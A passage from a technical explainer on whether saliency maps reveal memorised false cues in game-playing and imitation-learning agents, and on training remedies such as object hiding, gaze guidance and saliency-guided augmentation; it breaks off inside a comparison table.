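All of this assumes that someone can interpret the map, which is harder for agents trained on few levels. CoinRun can generate any number of levels, so researchers could measure this effect. For each of seven training-set sizes, they trained two agents using rewards and tested them on 10,000 new levels. They then split a hidden layer of each network into eight features and mapped how each feature affected the agent's value estimate.

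Two of the researchers independently judged how interpretable the features were, without seeing the number of training levels. They looked for features that responded consistently to the same kind of object, such as a coin or a buzzsaw, and affected the value estimate in a sensible way. The table averages the results over the two agents and the two judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
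|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so these differences did not show up in training performance. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly as the agent moved through a level, which suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps were left. The features it used for this responded to irrelevant background objects. This is one of the examples most similar to the nine blocks among those with reward-trained agents.

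The judgements were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%. The judges could also partly guess the number of training levels from how smooth the value estimate was. But the rise from below 20% to above 80% is large enough that the trend is probably real.

One explanation is that an agent trained on little variety does not need a general detector for coins or pits, because memorised combinations of pixels work just as well. If so, maps are hardest to read for the agents that most need checking, including those trained on a few human recordings. An engineer who finds a confusing map for an agent with a near-perfect training score should probably treat it as a mild warning and test the agent on new levels.

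A readable map can also be incomplete. The researchers took an agent trained on the full range of levels and altered its weights to disable the feature that detected buzzsaws. The share of levels it failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes hardly changed, so the agent had been using the feature. But when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, the share rose to 32.2%. The agent must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the map had not revealed. An agent that relies on background blocks could likewise have a second cue that nobody notices.

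### Human demonstrations and background blocks

There seems to be no published case of a saliency map showing that an agent trained on human demonstrations relied on background blocks. The *Sonic* agent is the closest match in a platform game, but it learned from reward. An unpublished case could exist, since some fellowship and student projects may never have become papers.

Research with human demonstrators has mostly concerned other cues. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses demonstrations from human experts, discusses the brake light on a dashboard and images that show the previous action. The bowl in Dai and colleagues' work on coffee-making robots is more like the blocks, because it was an incidental part of a scene that a human teacher had set up. That work is good evidence that human demonstrations can teach an agent to rely on the wrong object.

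The evidence that a saliency map would reveal the mistake comes from other agents. The hint pixels are evidence that maps can expose a false cue in an imitator, but the demonstrator there was a program. The evidence that maps can also pick out scenery nobody planted comes from the *Sonic* and CoinRun agents, which learned from reward.

These results should carry over to networks trained on human demonstrations. A saliency map depends only on the trained network and the frame, so the same calculation works wherever the training data came from. If a network relies on the blocks because it copied a human, blurring all of them together should change its output just as it would in a network trained on reward.

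The maps could still be harder to read in practice. Human players react late and inconsistently, so a clone's output may depend weakly on many things instead of strongly on one. A handful of recordings also has much less variety than even 100 CoinRun levels.

The missing experiment would take fairly little work. A person would play a few levels with nine blocks above every pit, and a few more with the blocks scattered at random. The scattered blocks would serve as a control, like the random hint pixels, because they don't predict when to jump. An engineer would train one clone on each set and compare their saliency maps at a pit, using a patch large enough to cover all nine blocks. Removing the blocks from both sets of levels would then show whether the clone whose map highlights them is the one that falls in.

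## When do saliency maps mislead, and how is a reading tested?

A viewer has to infer what the agent has learned from a saliency map, and can easily get it wrong. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argue that maps of game-playing agents are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. To find out whether an agent relies on something, a tester has to change that thing in the game and see what the agent does.

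### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about Atari agents, with 46 such claims in total. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three of the 46 (7%) came with any further experiment. The count is from 2019, so practice may have improved.

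One of the three tested claims concerned Ms. Pac-Man. The maps suggested that the agent had memorised Pac-Man's positions, so the researchers placed an extra pellet beside a route from training. The agent did not eat the pellet and repeated its old moves. The explanation of the "kill shot" in Pong was among the 43 untested claims.

Some claims were too vague to test. One was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could disprove this. Atrey and colleagues recommend that each claim state which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results, so that the behaviour can be checked.

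### Moving the tunnel

Blurring changes the picture without changing the state of the game, and it can produce frames that would never appear in the game. A network may respond oddly to these frames. Atrey and colleagues therefore tested agents that had learned from reward in ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers move the objects in the game.

They began with Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A well-known strategy is to send the ball through a gap in the wall, called a tunnel, to reach the top layers. The saliency map was bright at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, saliency at the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and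 paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern.

The saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, which is evidence against the agent having a general concept of tunnels. But the researchers measured saliency, not where the ball went, so the test doesn't show how well the agent could aim at a tunnel in a new place.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The game is deterministic, so the agent could have been using the score to look up its next move, much as the *Sonic* agent could use the timer. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. All four changed the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early.

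The map therefore correctly showed that the display mattered, but it was a poor measure of how much. The score's saliency followed nearly the same pattern under all four changes. Across three kinds of map, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was only −0.10 to 0.29.

The last test was about the enemies in Amidar, which seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. Blur maps of normal play gave this some support, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers directly changed the enemies' positions, the correlations shrank to between −0.13 and 0.13, so distance probably didn't make an enemy salient.

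Huber and colleagues object that a hypothesis can fail either because the map misrepresents the network or because the viewer misread an accurate map. The Breakout result looks more like a misreading. The tunnel may well have affected the output in the original frame, but the viewer wrongly assumed that any tunnel would.

### Two robot arms and a red cube

A map can also be a poor guide to which of two agents will fail. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) used reward to train two kinds of simulated robot arm, Jaco and Fetch, to reach for a red ball. They trained some agents with domain randomisation, which randomly changes the scene's colours and textures, and others without it. Some agents also received their joint positions as input. The researchers then added a red cube as wide as the ball.

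| Agent | Joint signals | Saliency on the cube | Success without the cube | Success with the cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaco, not randomised | No | Large | 99.5% | 27.4% |
| Jaco, not randomised | Yes | Minimal | 99.5% | 25.8% |
| Fetch, randomised | No | None reported | 98.3% | 91.3% |
| Fetch, randomised | Yes | Present | 99.7% | 96.3% |

Both Jaco agents lost more than 70 percentage points, although their maps differed greatly. An engineer who trusted the maps would have approved the second agent. Among the Fetch agents, the one with saliency on the cube lost less than the one without, but the difference is small and could be due to chance.

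Each map came from the best agent of its type, but the success rates are averages over several training runs, so the mapped agents may not have been typical.

The researchers also found that, with the blur method, some agents responded to the blurred spot as if it were the target. They replaced the blur with a patch from an average of many frames, which gave cleaner maps, but the mismatches in the table remained.

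### Maps that barely depend on the network

Some saliency maps hardly reflect the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map each time. A map that stays the same as the learned weights disappear can't be showing what the network learned.

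Plain gradient maps passed this check, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps did not change even when every weight was random.

In a second check, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit's label was unrelated to its shape.

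Maps that failed the checks looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without using a trained network. In the platform game, nine blocks have a lot of edges, so an edge-like map would highlight them even for an agent that jumps only at pits. An engineer who already suspected that the agent was responding to the blocks would take the map as confirmation. Adebayo and colleagues warn about this kind of confirmation bias.

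Inspecting a map closely is not enough to avoid this problem. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, and their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several of the network's layers had been randomized. The outline came from the photograph, and the map's signed values had almost no correlation with those of the original map. The simplest rule for relevance propagation is often equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, so it carries the same risk.

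Huber and colleagues instead tested saliency maps of Atari agents by starting with a completely hidden frame and uncovering the pixels from most to least salient. If a map is accurate, the agent's estimate of future reward should recover quickly. The table shows the maps' scores for a Ms. Pac-Man agent, where higher is better.

| How the map was made | Test hides pixels with black | Test hides pixels with random colours |
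|---|---|---|
| Covering patches with black | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Covering patches with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| At random, as a baseline | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each real map did clearly better than the random one in one test and worse in the other. A map made by covering patches therefore shows how the agent responds to one kind of alteration, and may not apply to another.

### When nobody knows what to look for

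An engineer looking for memorisation usually doesn't know which cue to suspect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this situation with image classifiers. The researchers planted false cues in the training images, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands. Saliency maps could reveal a visible cue if the researchers knew about it and used images that contained it. With only ordinary images, the maps could not reliably separate the faulty models from sound ones. The maps also highlighted cues that a model did not use.

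The researchers then asked 200 people to judge whether models were fit for use. Saliency maps did not help the participants detect the faulty models, even when the researchers had warned them about possible cues. This result is more discouraging than that of the survey in which students compared Breakout agents, where the hint pixels were easy to spot. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives more reason to hope that some explanation methods can detect unknown cues. It compares explanations from models with and without the cue, but an engineer with one suspect agent has no version without the cue to compare it with.

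Researchers still have little to check an agent's saliency map against. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) built a replica of the Atari console in which every operation is known and gradients can be computed, so researchers can compare explanations with the true mechanism. So far they have tried this on how the joystick affects the screen, which involves no trained agent.

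### In defence of saliency maps

A blur map is made by blurring parts of the image and measuring how the output changes, so a bright spot shows that this particular blur changed the output. If blurring the tunnel changes the output, that alone doesn't establish that the agent aims at tunnels.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some failures on the sanity checks may come from the tasks used in the tests rather than from the saliency methods. They still consider the evaluation of saliency maps an unsolved problem.

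Comparing maps across checkpoints and methods, as Beylier and colleagues do, removes some artefacts. Edges that stay the same throughout training can't explain why saliency moves, and one method's quirks are unlikely to appear in all the others. But comparisons can still mislead, as the difference between the two Jaco agents' maps did, even though the agents had the same task and the same saliency method. Beylier and colleagues accept that maps alone can't establish what a policy uses, so they also recoloured the bricks in Breakout.

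*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to test behaviour directly as well. It proves that methods whose scores add up to the change in the model's output and combine linearly across models can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour, including whether it uses a false cue. Running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can do better.

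### Testing the blocks

Suppose a map of the platform-game agent is bright over the nine blocks above a pit. An engineer can test whether the agent relies on them as follows:

1. Write down what the reading predicts. Here, the blocks are salient, so the agent has learned to treat them as its signal to jump, and it will run into a pit that has no blocks. If it clears such pits as often as before, the reading is wrong.
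2. Make pairs of levels that differ in one respect, by editing the level and not the image. Make the change before the episode starts, because an agent with memory may remember the earlier version.
3. Keep the pit where it is and remove the blocks. In separate levels, move them, recolour them, and swap them for nine tiles of other scenery.
4. Keep the blocks where they are and fill in the pit. In another level, move the pit.
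5. In each version, record the probability of jumping at the original pit's edge and the return over whole episodes.
6. Make an equally large change elsewhere, such as removing nine cloud tiles from the same screen, and compare its effect with that of changing the blocks.

Each change should be small and realistic. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a similar principle for explanations of what would have to change for a model to decide differently, which should alter as few features as possible. The blocks suit this kind of test because nobody can stand on them, so removing them leaves the task the same. If they were platforms, removing them would also remove a route through the level, and the agent might fail for that reason.

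An agent that follows the pit and one that follows the blocks should respond differently:

| Change | Agent that follows the pit | Agent that follows the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the blocks | Clears the pit | Runs into the pit |
| Move the blocks three tiles earlier | Jumps at the pit | Jumps three tiles early |
| Recolour the blocks | Clears the pit | Fails if it relies on their colour |
| Swap the blocks for other scenery | Clears the pit | Fails unless any scenery will do |
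| Fill in the pit | Runs on | Jumps on flat ground |
| Move the pit | Jumps at the new place | Jumps at the old place |

The test needs an equal change elsewhere because any unfamiliar picture can disturb an agent. Suppose the agent jumps with probability 0.99 normally, 0.15 without the blocks and 0.95 without the clouds. Removing the blocks lowers the probability by 0.84 and removing the clouds lowers it by 0.04, so about 0.80 of the 0.84 drop is specific to the blocks. If removing the clouds had lowered the probability to 0.20, the agent would be fragile in general, and little of the drop would be specific to the blocks. Beylier and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they recoloured the score display and the wall in Breakout.

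The engineer can also add blocks where there is no pit. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used a similar test to check whether a model relied on a cue they had planted. They added the cue to images that lacked it and counted how often the model switched to the cue's associated answer. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time. In the platform game, the equivalent measure is the share of flat stretches where adding nine blocks makes the agent jump.

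Both the agent's actions and its return should be measured, because removing the blocks can change one without changing the other. For example, the agent may jump slightly later without the blocks but still clear every pit. In that case, it probably uses the blocks to time its jumps. That could still matter at a wider pit, so the engineer should test one.

### What the results mean

If removing the blocks makes the agent fall in and removing the clouds does not, the agent has memorised the blocks. Filling in the pit then shows whether the blocks alone are enough to trigger a jump. The *Sonic* researchers similarly supported their reading of the timer by blacking out the scoreboard and training new agents.

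The blocks can also be salient but harmless. Suppose the toy agent has a weight of 0.6 on the pit and 0.4 shared among the nine blocks, and still jumps when the total is above 0.5. A patch that covers all nine blocks gives them a score of ½(0.4)² = 0.08, against 0.18 for the pit, so they show clearly on the map. Yet the agent jumps at a pit without blocks, where the total is 0.6, and runs on over flat ground with blocks, where it is 0.4. The blocks don't change what it does in either case, although they would if something like fog reduced the pit's signal by a third.

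The opposite case, where a harmful cue may not be salient, is more dangerous. The earlier agent needs to detect only one of the nine blocks, so testing small patches produces a blank map, but the agent falls in as soon as all nine blocks disappear. The Jaco agent with minimal saliency on the red cube may be a real example. Engineers should therefore also test plausible cues that are dark on the map, starting with whatever was the same in every recording.

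If the agent keeps jumping at the same spot whatever happens to the pit and the blocks, it is following something else, such as a timer, a memorised series of moves or a cue in the scenery. Adding a short stretch of flat ground at the start of the level can show whether the cue is in the scenery. An agent that counts time or steps will jump too early, while one that follows a cloud or a tree will still jump beside it.

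## Which changes to imitation training reduce memorisation without losing the skill?

The most reliable way to stop an agent from jumping at the blocks is to add recordings in which the blocks and the jump don't occur together. When that isn't practical, engineers can hide parts of the image during training, let the agent play to find out which inputs help it, or ask the demonstrator what mattered. Most of these methods also improve play on the original task. The main risk is hiding something the agent needs.

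### More varied demonstrations

In the toy game, as explained earlier, one recorded jump over a pit without blocks gives the pit a weight of 1 and each block a weight of 0. A recording in which the human keeps running on flat ground with nine blocks above it would also work, because the block weights would have to add up to 0, leaving the full weight of 1 for the pit.

Training time depends on what share of the recorded pits appear without blocks. If half the pits are bare, gradient descent takes about 11 times longer to separate the pit from the blocks than to learn to jump when both are present, and a hundred times longer if only one in ten is bare. An engineer can raise the share without new recordings by showing the bare pits more often during training, but a network may memorise a handful of frames if it sees them repeatedly.

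Varying the demonstrations shouldn't reduce the agent's skill, since every added frame is a correct example of the task. But it takes the demonstrator's time, and someone has to think of the right detail to vary. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* that demonstrations are expensive to collect, so data sets often favour variety in the task over variety in appearance.

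In a video game, the engineer can edit the recordings instead. Deleting the blocks from half of the frames, while keeping the human's actions, has the same effect as making half of the pits bare. Deleting them from every frame is riskier because the block weights then get no training, so a network that starts from random weights keeps its initial, arbitrary reaction to blocks.

Even so, removing a cue completely can work. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, cloned a program that played Pong. A clone trained on ordinary images relied on the score display and played poorly whether or not the display was visible. A clone trained with the display masked played well in both cases. The *Sonic* agents similarly improved when they trained without the scoreboard.

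### Cropping, recolouring and overlays

Data augmentation randomly changes the training images but keeps the recorded actions the same. Nobody has to know which detail is misleading to use it. A random crop keeps most of the image and stretches it to full size, and colour jitter randomly alters the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

Cropping usually moves the pit and the blocks together, and colour jitter changes the colours of both, so neither method separates the pit from the blocks. They can make an agent less sensitive to the blocks' exact position or colour, but it can still use the blocks as its signal to jump.

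A random overlay is a stronger change. It blends each training image x with an unrelated image x₀:

x* = Mx + (1 − M)x₀,

where M is the share of the original that remains, such as 0.5.

Zhuang and colleagues compared these methods on human demonstrations of four simulated robot tasks, using three kinds of policy. They then changed the lighting, the background, or the other objects in the scene (distractors). They measured the performance gap, which is the success rate in the ordinary scene of a policy trained with random crops, minus the tested policy's success rate in the changed scene. A method that ruined the robot's skill would therefore also have a large gap.

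| Change to the scene | Crop | Crop and colour jitter | Crop and overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Lighting and shadows | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Background | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Distractors | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

Colour jitter helped with simple lighting changes but did little for new backgrounds or distractors. Training included jitter only in a final 50 rounds, so the comparison is slightly unfair to it. Overlays helped with every kind of change. On a real robot that picked up and placed a toy, they reduced the gap from 0.71 to 0.18.

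These results show that overlays make a policy less sensitive to how a scene looks, but they don't necessarily stop it from memorising. An overlay with a constant M weakens the pit and the blocks equally, so it doesn't train the agent to favour one over the other.

Augmentation can also remove information the agent needs. A crop can cut off a pit at the edge of the screen, and colour jitter can obscure the colour of a traffic light. Dai and colleagues, who studied the coffee-making robots, warn that randomising colours can hurt a robot's performance when its task depends on colour.

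In Park and colleagues' Atari experiments, cutout, which blanks out a random patch of the image, lowered the average score in Breakout from 5.7 to 1.0, probably because it sometimes hid the ball. Randomly shifting the image more than doubled the score in Seaquest, from 454.4 to 1,016.8, but lowered it in Pong from 3.2 to −0.1.

### Hiding whole objects

Random hiding can break up a false cue if it removes the whole cue at once. Treat the pit as one object and the nine blocks as another, and suppose training hides each of them half the time, independently. The human still jumped, so the target is still 1. If p is the pit's weight and b is the total weight of the blocks, the average squared error at a recorded pit is

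¼[(p + b − 1)² + (p − 1)² + (b − 1)² + 1].

The four terms are for frames that show both objects, only the pit, only the blocks, and neither. Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2p + b = 2 and p + 2b = 2, so p and b are both 2/3.

The agent now jumps at a bare pit, where the total is 2/3, but it also jumps at bare blocks. It learns the first behaviour from frames with the blocks hidden, which are correct examples of the task because they show the human jumping at a bare pit. It learns the second from frames with the pit hidden, which show the human jumping at blocks over flat ground, something the human would never do.

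| What training hides, half the time | Pit's weight | Blocks' total weight | At a bare pit | At bare blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.90 | Falls in | Jumps |
| Each of the ten inputs separately | 0.18 | 1.64 | Falls in | Jumps |
| The pit and the group of blocks | 0.67 | 0.67 | Jumps | Jumps |
| Only the group of blocks | 1 | 0 | Jumps | Runs on |

Hiding each input independently, as ordinary dropout does, barely helps because all nine blocks are hidden together in only one frame in 512. Hiding only the blocks works perfectly, but the engineer has to know already that the blocks are the problem.

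OREO, Park and colleagues' method, hides whole objects without anyone labelling them. It first trains a network to compress each image into a grid of cells, each holding one of 512 codes. Cells that show similar things tend to get the same or similar codes. While the policy trains, OREO randomly selects each code with a probability of one half and blanks every cell that holds a selected code. Nine identical blocks would probably share a code or two, so they would often disappear together.

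Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, following the design of de Haan and colleagues. They used demonstrations from a program and reported scores on a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%.

| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| Cutout | 69.5% | 42.0% |
| Dropout | 79.0% | 47.4% |
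| Random shift | 88.1% | 47.6% |
| DropBlock, which hides patches of neighbouring features | 91.7% | 49.8% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 51.2% |

OREO scored below plain cloning in only two games, Asterix and Breakout. The median score rose much less than the mean, so a few games account for much of the improvement. OREO took six hours to train instead of three.

OREO also helps when the demonstrator is human. *GABRIL* reports that, across 15 Atari games, OREO improved on plain cloning by an average of 13.0% in the normal versions and 11.3% in versions that show the previous action on the screen.

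When OREO hides half of the features, it doubles the rest to keep the total near the level the network will receive during play. In the toy game, this doubling would halve the learned weights to 1/3 each. The agent would then need both cues to reach the threshold of 0.5, so it would fall into a bare pit. Deep networks are not this simple, but the example shows why an agent trained with random hiding still needs a test on bare pits.

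### Finding the right inputs by playing

De Haan and colleagues try to find out which inputs the agent should use, instead of spreading its reliance over all of them. A mask G is a list of zeros and ones that says which of the n inputs the policy receives. The method has two stages, and in its simplest form it works like this:

1. Draw a random mask for each training example and set the hidden inputs to zero.
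2. Give the network the masked inputs along with the mask, and train it to predict the expert's action. One network thereby learns a policy for each of the 2ⁿ masks.
3. Draw a mask, play an episode with the matching policy and record the return.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the return from the mask. It gives each input a number for how much that input helps.
5. Draw the next mask, favouring the inputs that seem to help, and repeat. At the end, keep the most probable mask.

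With the regression, the agent doesn't have to play with every mask. Thirty inputs give more than a billion masks, but the regression estimates only 30 numbers and a constant. The first stage of training is much like dropout, except that a dropout policy still uses every input after training, including the misleading ones.

On MountainCar and the hopping robot, the method took tens of episodes to find the correct mask and come close to the reward of an agent that never received the previous action. GAIL, an alternative method, trains an imitator by trial and error to produce behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from the expert's. It needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on the hopping robot.

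For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, using a network trained to give each feature of the scene its own number. The method performed as well as an agent that did not see the printed action in Pong and UpNDown, and improved on plain cloning in Enduro. Dropout helped only in UpNDown. When the researchers randomised the numbers that the method had rejected in Pong, the printed digit changed but the ball and paddles stayed the same, so the method had correctly rejected the digit and kept the ball and paddles.

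Policies that worked from the compressed frames played somewhat worse even without a misleading symbol. The method also depends on the features being separate. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the reward after 30 episodes of play fell from −137 to −145.

### Asking the expert during play

If there is no score to learn from, the agent can learn from further feedback from the expert. The best-known method for this is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced as a remedy for drift. The agent plays, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the agent reached, and the agent retrains on all the data so far. Repeating this gives the agent examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

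De Haan and colleagues adapted this idea to choosing a mask. They asked the expert only about the situations in which policies with different masks disagreed most. On MountainCar and the hopping robot, this earned more reward than DAgger with far fewer questions. DAgger needed hundreds of answers to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the hopping robot. Answering that many questions would exhaust a human expert, though a program can do it.

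Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward, because some disagreements matter much more than others.

Both kinds of search work better for the brake light than for the blocks, because relying on the brake light causes failures even on familiar roads. An agent that follows the blocks plays the recorded levels perfectly, so a search on those levels can't distinguish it from an agent that follows the pit. The engineer would have to search on levels where blocks and pits don't always coincide. DAgger would work well on those levels, because an expert who answers "jump" at a pit without blocks supplies the example that the recordings lacked.

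*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) randomises how each demonstration starts, which avoids the need for rewards or questions to the expert. At the first moment of an episode, there is no past that could link a brake light to the driver's next action. The method keeps a feature only if, in the first image, it is statistically related to some part of the starting state that is also related to the expert's next few actions. It hides the other features.

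With enough data and under certain assumptions, this method provably never hides a feature the expert uses. In two simulated control tasks with a program as the expert, it clearly beat plain cloning. It did almost as well as hiding the planted cue by hand in one task but fell short in the other, probably because the features weren't fully separate. However, it wouldn't hide the blocks if every level has them above its pits, because the blocks are then related to where the pits are from the first frame.

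### Using the demonstrator's gaze

A human demonstrator who looks at the pit and not at the clouds is giving away useful information. Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, add a term to the training objective that penalises the network for missing what the human looked at. The term is

Σ g log(g/f),

where g is the share of the human's gaze at each location and f is the share of the network's activity there, taken from its last image-processing layer. If the human looks only at the pit and the pit has 10% of the activity, the penalty is 2.30. If its share rises to 50%, the penalty falls to 0.69.

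Saran and colleagues wanted to leave the network free to use things the human didn't look at, because those can matter too. But the shares of activity add up to 1, so a larger share at the pit leaves less for everything else. The agent needs gaze data only during training.

Across 20 Atari games, the gaze term improved the clones' scores by an average of 95.1% when they were trained on 15 minutes of human play per game, and by 86.2% with 300 minutes. Printing the previous action on the screen lowered scores by an average of 34.0% for clones trained with the gaze term and 47.8% for clones trained without it, so the term reduced causal confusion but didn't remove it.

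*GABRIL* later found a much smaller gain than 95%. With human demonstrations from 15 games, the same gaze term improved on cloning by only 1.4%, and by 0.8% when the previous action was shown on the screen. The researchers had collected new demonstrations because cloning worked poorly on the earlier data set. Those low starting scores may explain much of the difference, because they can greatly inflate an average of percentage gains. For example, a game in which the score rises from 10 to 50 counts as a 400% gain.

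*GABRIL* instead penalises the squared difference between the network's activity and the human's gaze, which directly discourages activity where the human didn't look. Its gaze map for each frame also includes where the human looked slightly earlier and later, because people remember what they have just seen and often look ahead to what will matter next. The method improved on cloning by an average of 13.0% in the normal games and 27.1% when the previous action was shown on the screen. Scores rose in 12 of the 15 normal games, so the penalty did little harm to the original skill.

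*GABRIL* also reports results for a simulated car trained on 200 human drives. The driving score, out of 100, rose from 49.68 to 57.90 on familiar routes and from 17.03 to 25.55 on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. The gaze term of Saran and colleagues did worse than plain cloning on both sets of routes. AGIL, an older method that gives the policy a second copy of the image masked by predicted gaze, scored 25.44 on the new routes, almost the same as *GABRIL*. Each method had only one trained model, so small differences mean little.

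Human gaze doesn't separate a false cue well from a real one close to it. *GABRIL* represents each glance in an Atari game as a blob with a standard deviation of 15 pixels, in a frame 84 pixels wide. If the player looks at a pit, the blocks directly above it would fall inside the blob, and the network could keep using them. *GABRIL* also says that its method isn't designed for the copycat problem, because gaze shows where the relevant things are but doesn't stop the agent from working out its previous action.

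### Letting the demonstrator name what matters

In CIVIL, a method from Dai and colleagues, the demonstrator shows which objects matter by sticking small printed markers on them, and describes the task aloud while guiding the robot, for example by saying "pick up the cup". Software finds those objects in the camera images and blacks out everything else. It also paints over the markers so that the robot can't learn to look for them.

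The robot first learns the task from the masked images. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the finished robot works without markers or instructions.

The second step could reintroduce the false cue. In the toy game, the second network would have to work out from all ten inputs whether there is a pit. If every pit in its training images has nine blocks above it, the original ten-weight problem returns, and the blocks would get most of the weight. Dai and colleagues recommend adding images with the objects arranged differently when possible, which would solve this. These images need labels for the important objects but no new demonstrations.

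In a simulated task, robots had to pick up a red block that was always on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the centre, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. At familiar positions, CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the others more than 50%. Some of CIVIL's advantage may come from the extra images, which showed randomly arranged scenes and so could have included blocks in the centre.

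A user study gives better evidence about people with limited time. Ten participants each had five minutes to teach a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with markers and speech and once without. They gave about 9 demonstrations with the extra information and 11 without it. Each method then learned from seven minutes of this data. CIVIL, trained on 13 demonstrations, succeeded in more than 77% of tests. Plain cloning, trained on 15, succeeded in about 40%. A third of the test scenes had the coffee machine in a new position.

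CIVIL depends on the quality of the demonstrator's account. If the demonstrator forgets to mention an important object, the software blacks it out, and the robot has to learn the task without seeing it.

### Using saliency during training

Saliency maps can guide augmentation as well as diagnose problems. Zhuang and colleagues' method, RoboSaGA, computes a gradient-based map of what affects the output of the policy's image-processing network. It then blends each training image with an unrelated one, as in a random overlay, but keeps more of the original where saliency is high. In the formula for overlays, M becomes

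M = min(saliency, 0.8),

with saliency scaled to run from 0 to 1. Even the most salient pixel therefore gets 20% of its value from the other image. RoboSaGA alters half of the demonstrations in each training batch.

Zhuang and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods on three of the simulated tasks. "Guided erase" uses the same saliency map but either keeps a pixel or replaces it completely. The table shows the performance gap for the simplest kind of policy.

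| Change to the scene | Crop | Guided erase | Random overlay | RoboSaGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Distractors | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Guided erase works well against distractors because it replaces the areas where they would appear. It helps less with new backgrounds because it never alters the pixels around the important objects. RoboSaGA handles both distractors and new backgrounds, and it maintained performance in the original scenes. On the real robot, its gap was only 0.05.

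RoboSaGA could make overfitting worse in an agent that has already memorised the wrong cue. If a policy relies on the blocks and ignores the pit, its saliency map is bright at the blocks. RoboSaGA would then preserve the blocks and cover the pit, making the policy rely even more on the blocks. The tests changed backgrounds, lighting and objects but didn't include a cue that predicted the human's actions, so we can't tell from them how serious this risk is.

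A map from another source avoids the problem. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which has learned from both images and text, to mark the important regions of each frame. It trains the policy with the objective

cloning error + λ‖(1 − g) ⊙ ψ²‖,

where g is the map, ψ is the activity in the policy's image-processing layers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Activity outside the marked regions adds to the penalty. The policy's own habits can't affect the map, but the vision-language model has to choose the right objects.

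### Choosing a remedy

The table compares the main remedies. Gains are relative to plain cloning unless it says otherwise.

| Remedy | Extra information needed | What it addresses | Result with a false cue or a changed scene | Result on the original task | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pits added to the recordings | New demonstrations, or edits to old ones | Scenery | Blocks' weight falls to 0 | No loss | Toy calculation |
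| Crop and colour jitter | None | Appearance | Average gap of 0.55 for backgrounds and distractors, against 0.60 for crop alone | Crop improves it | Human |
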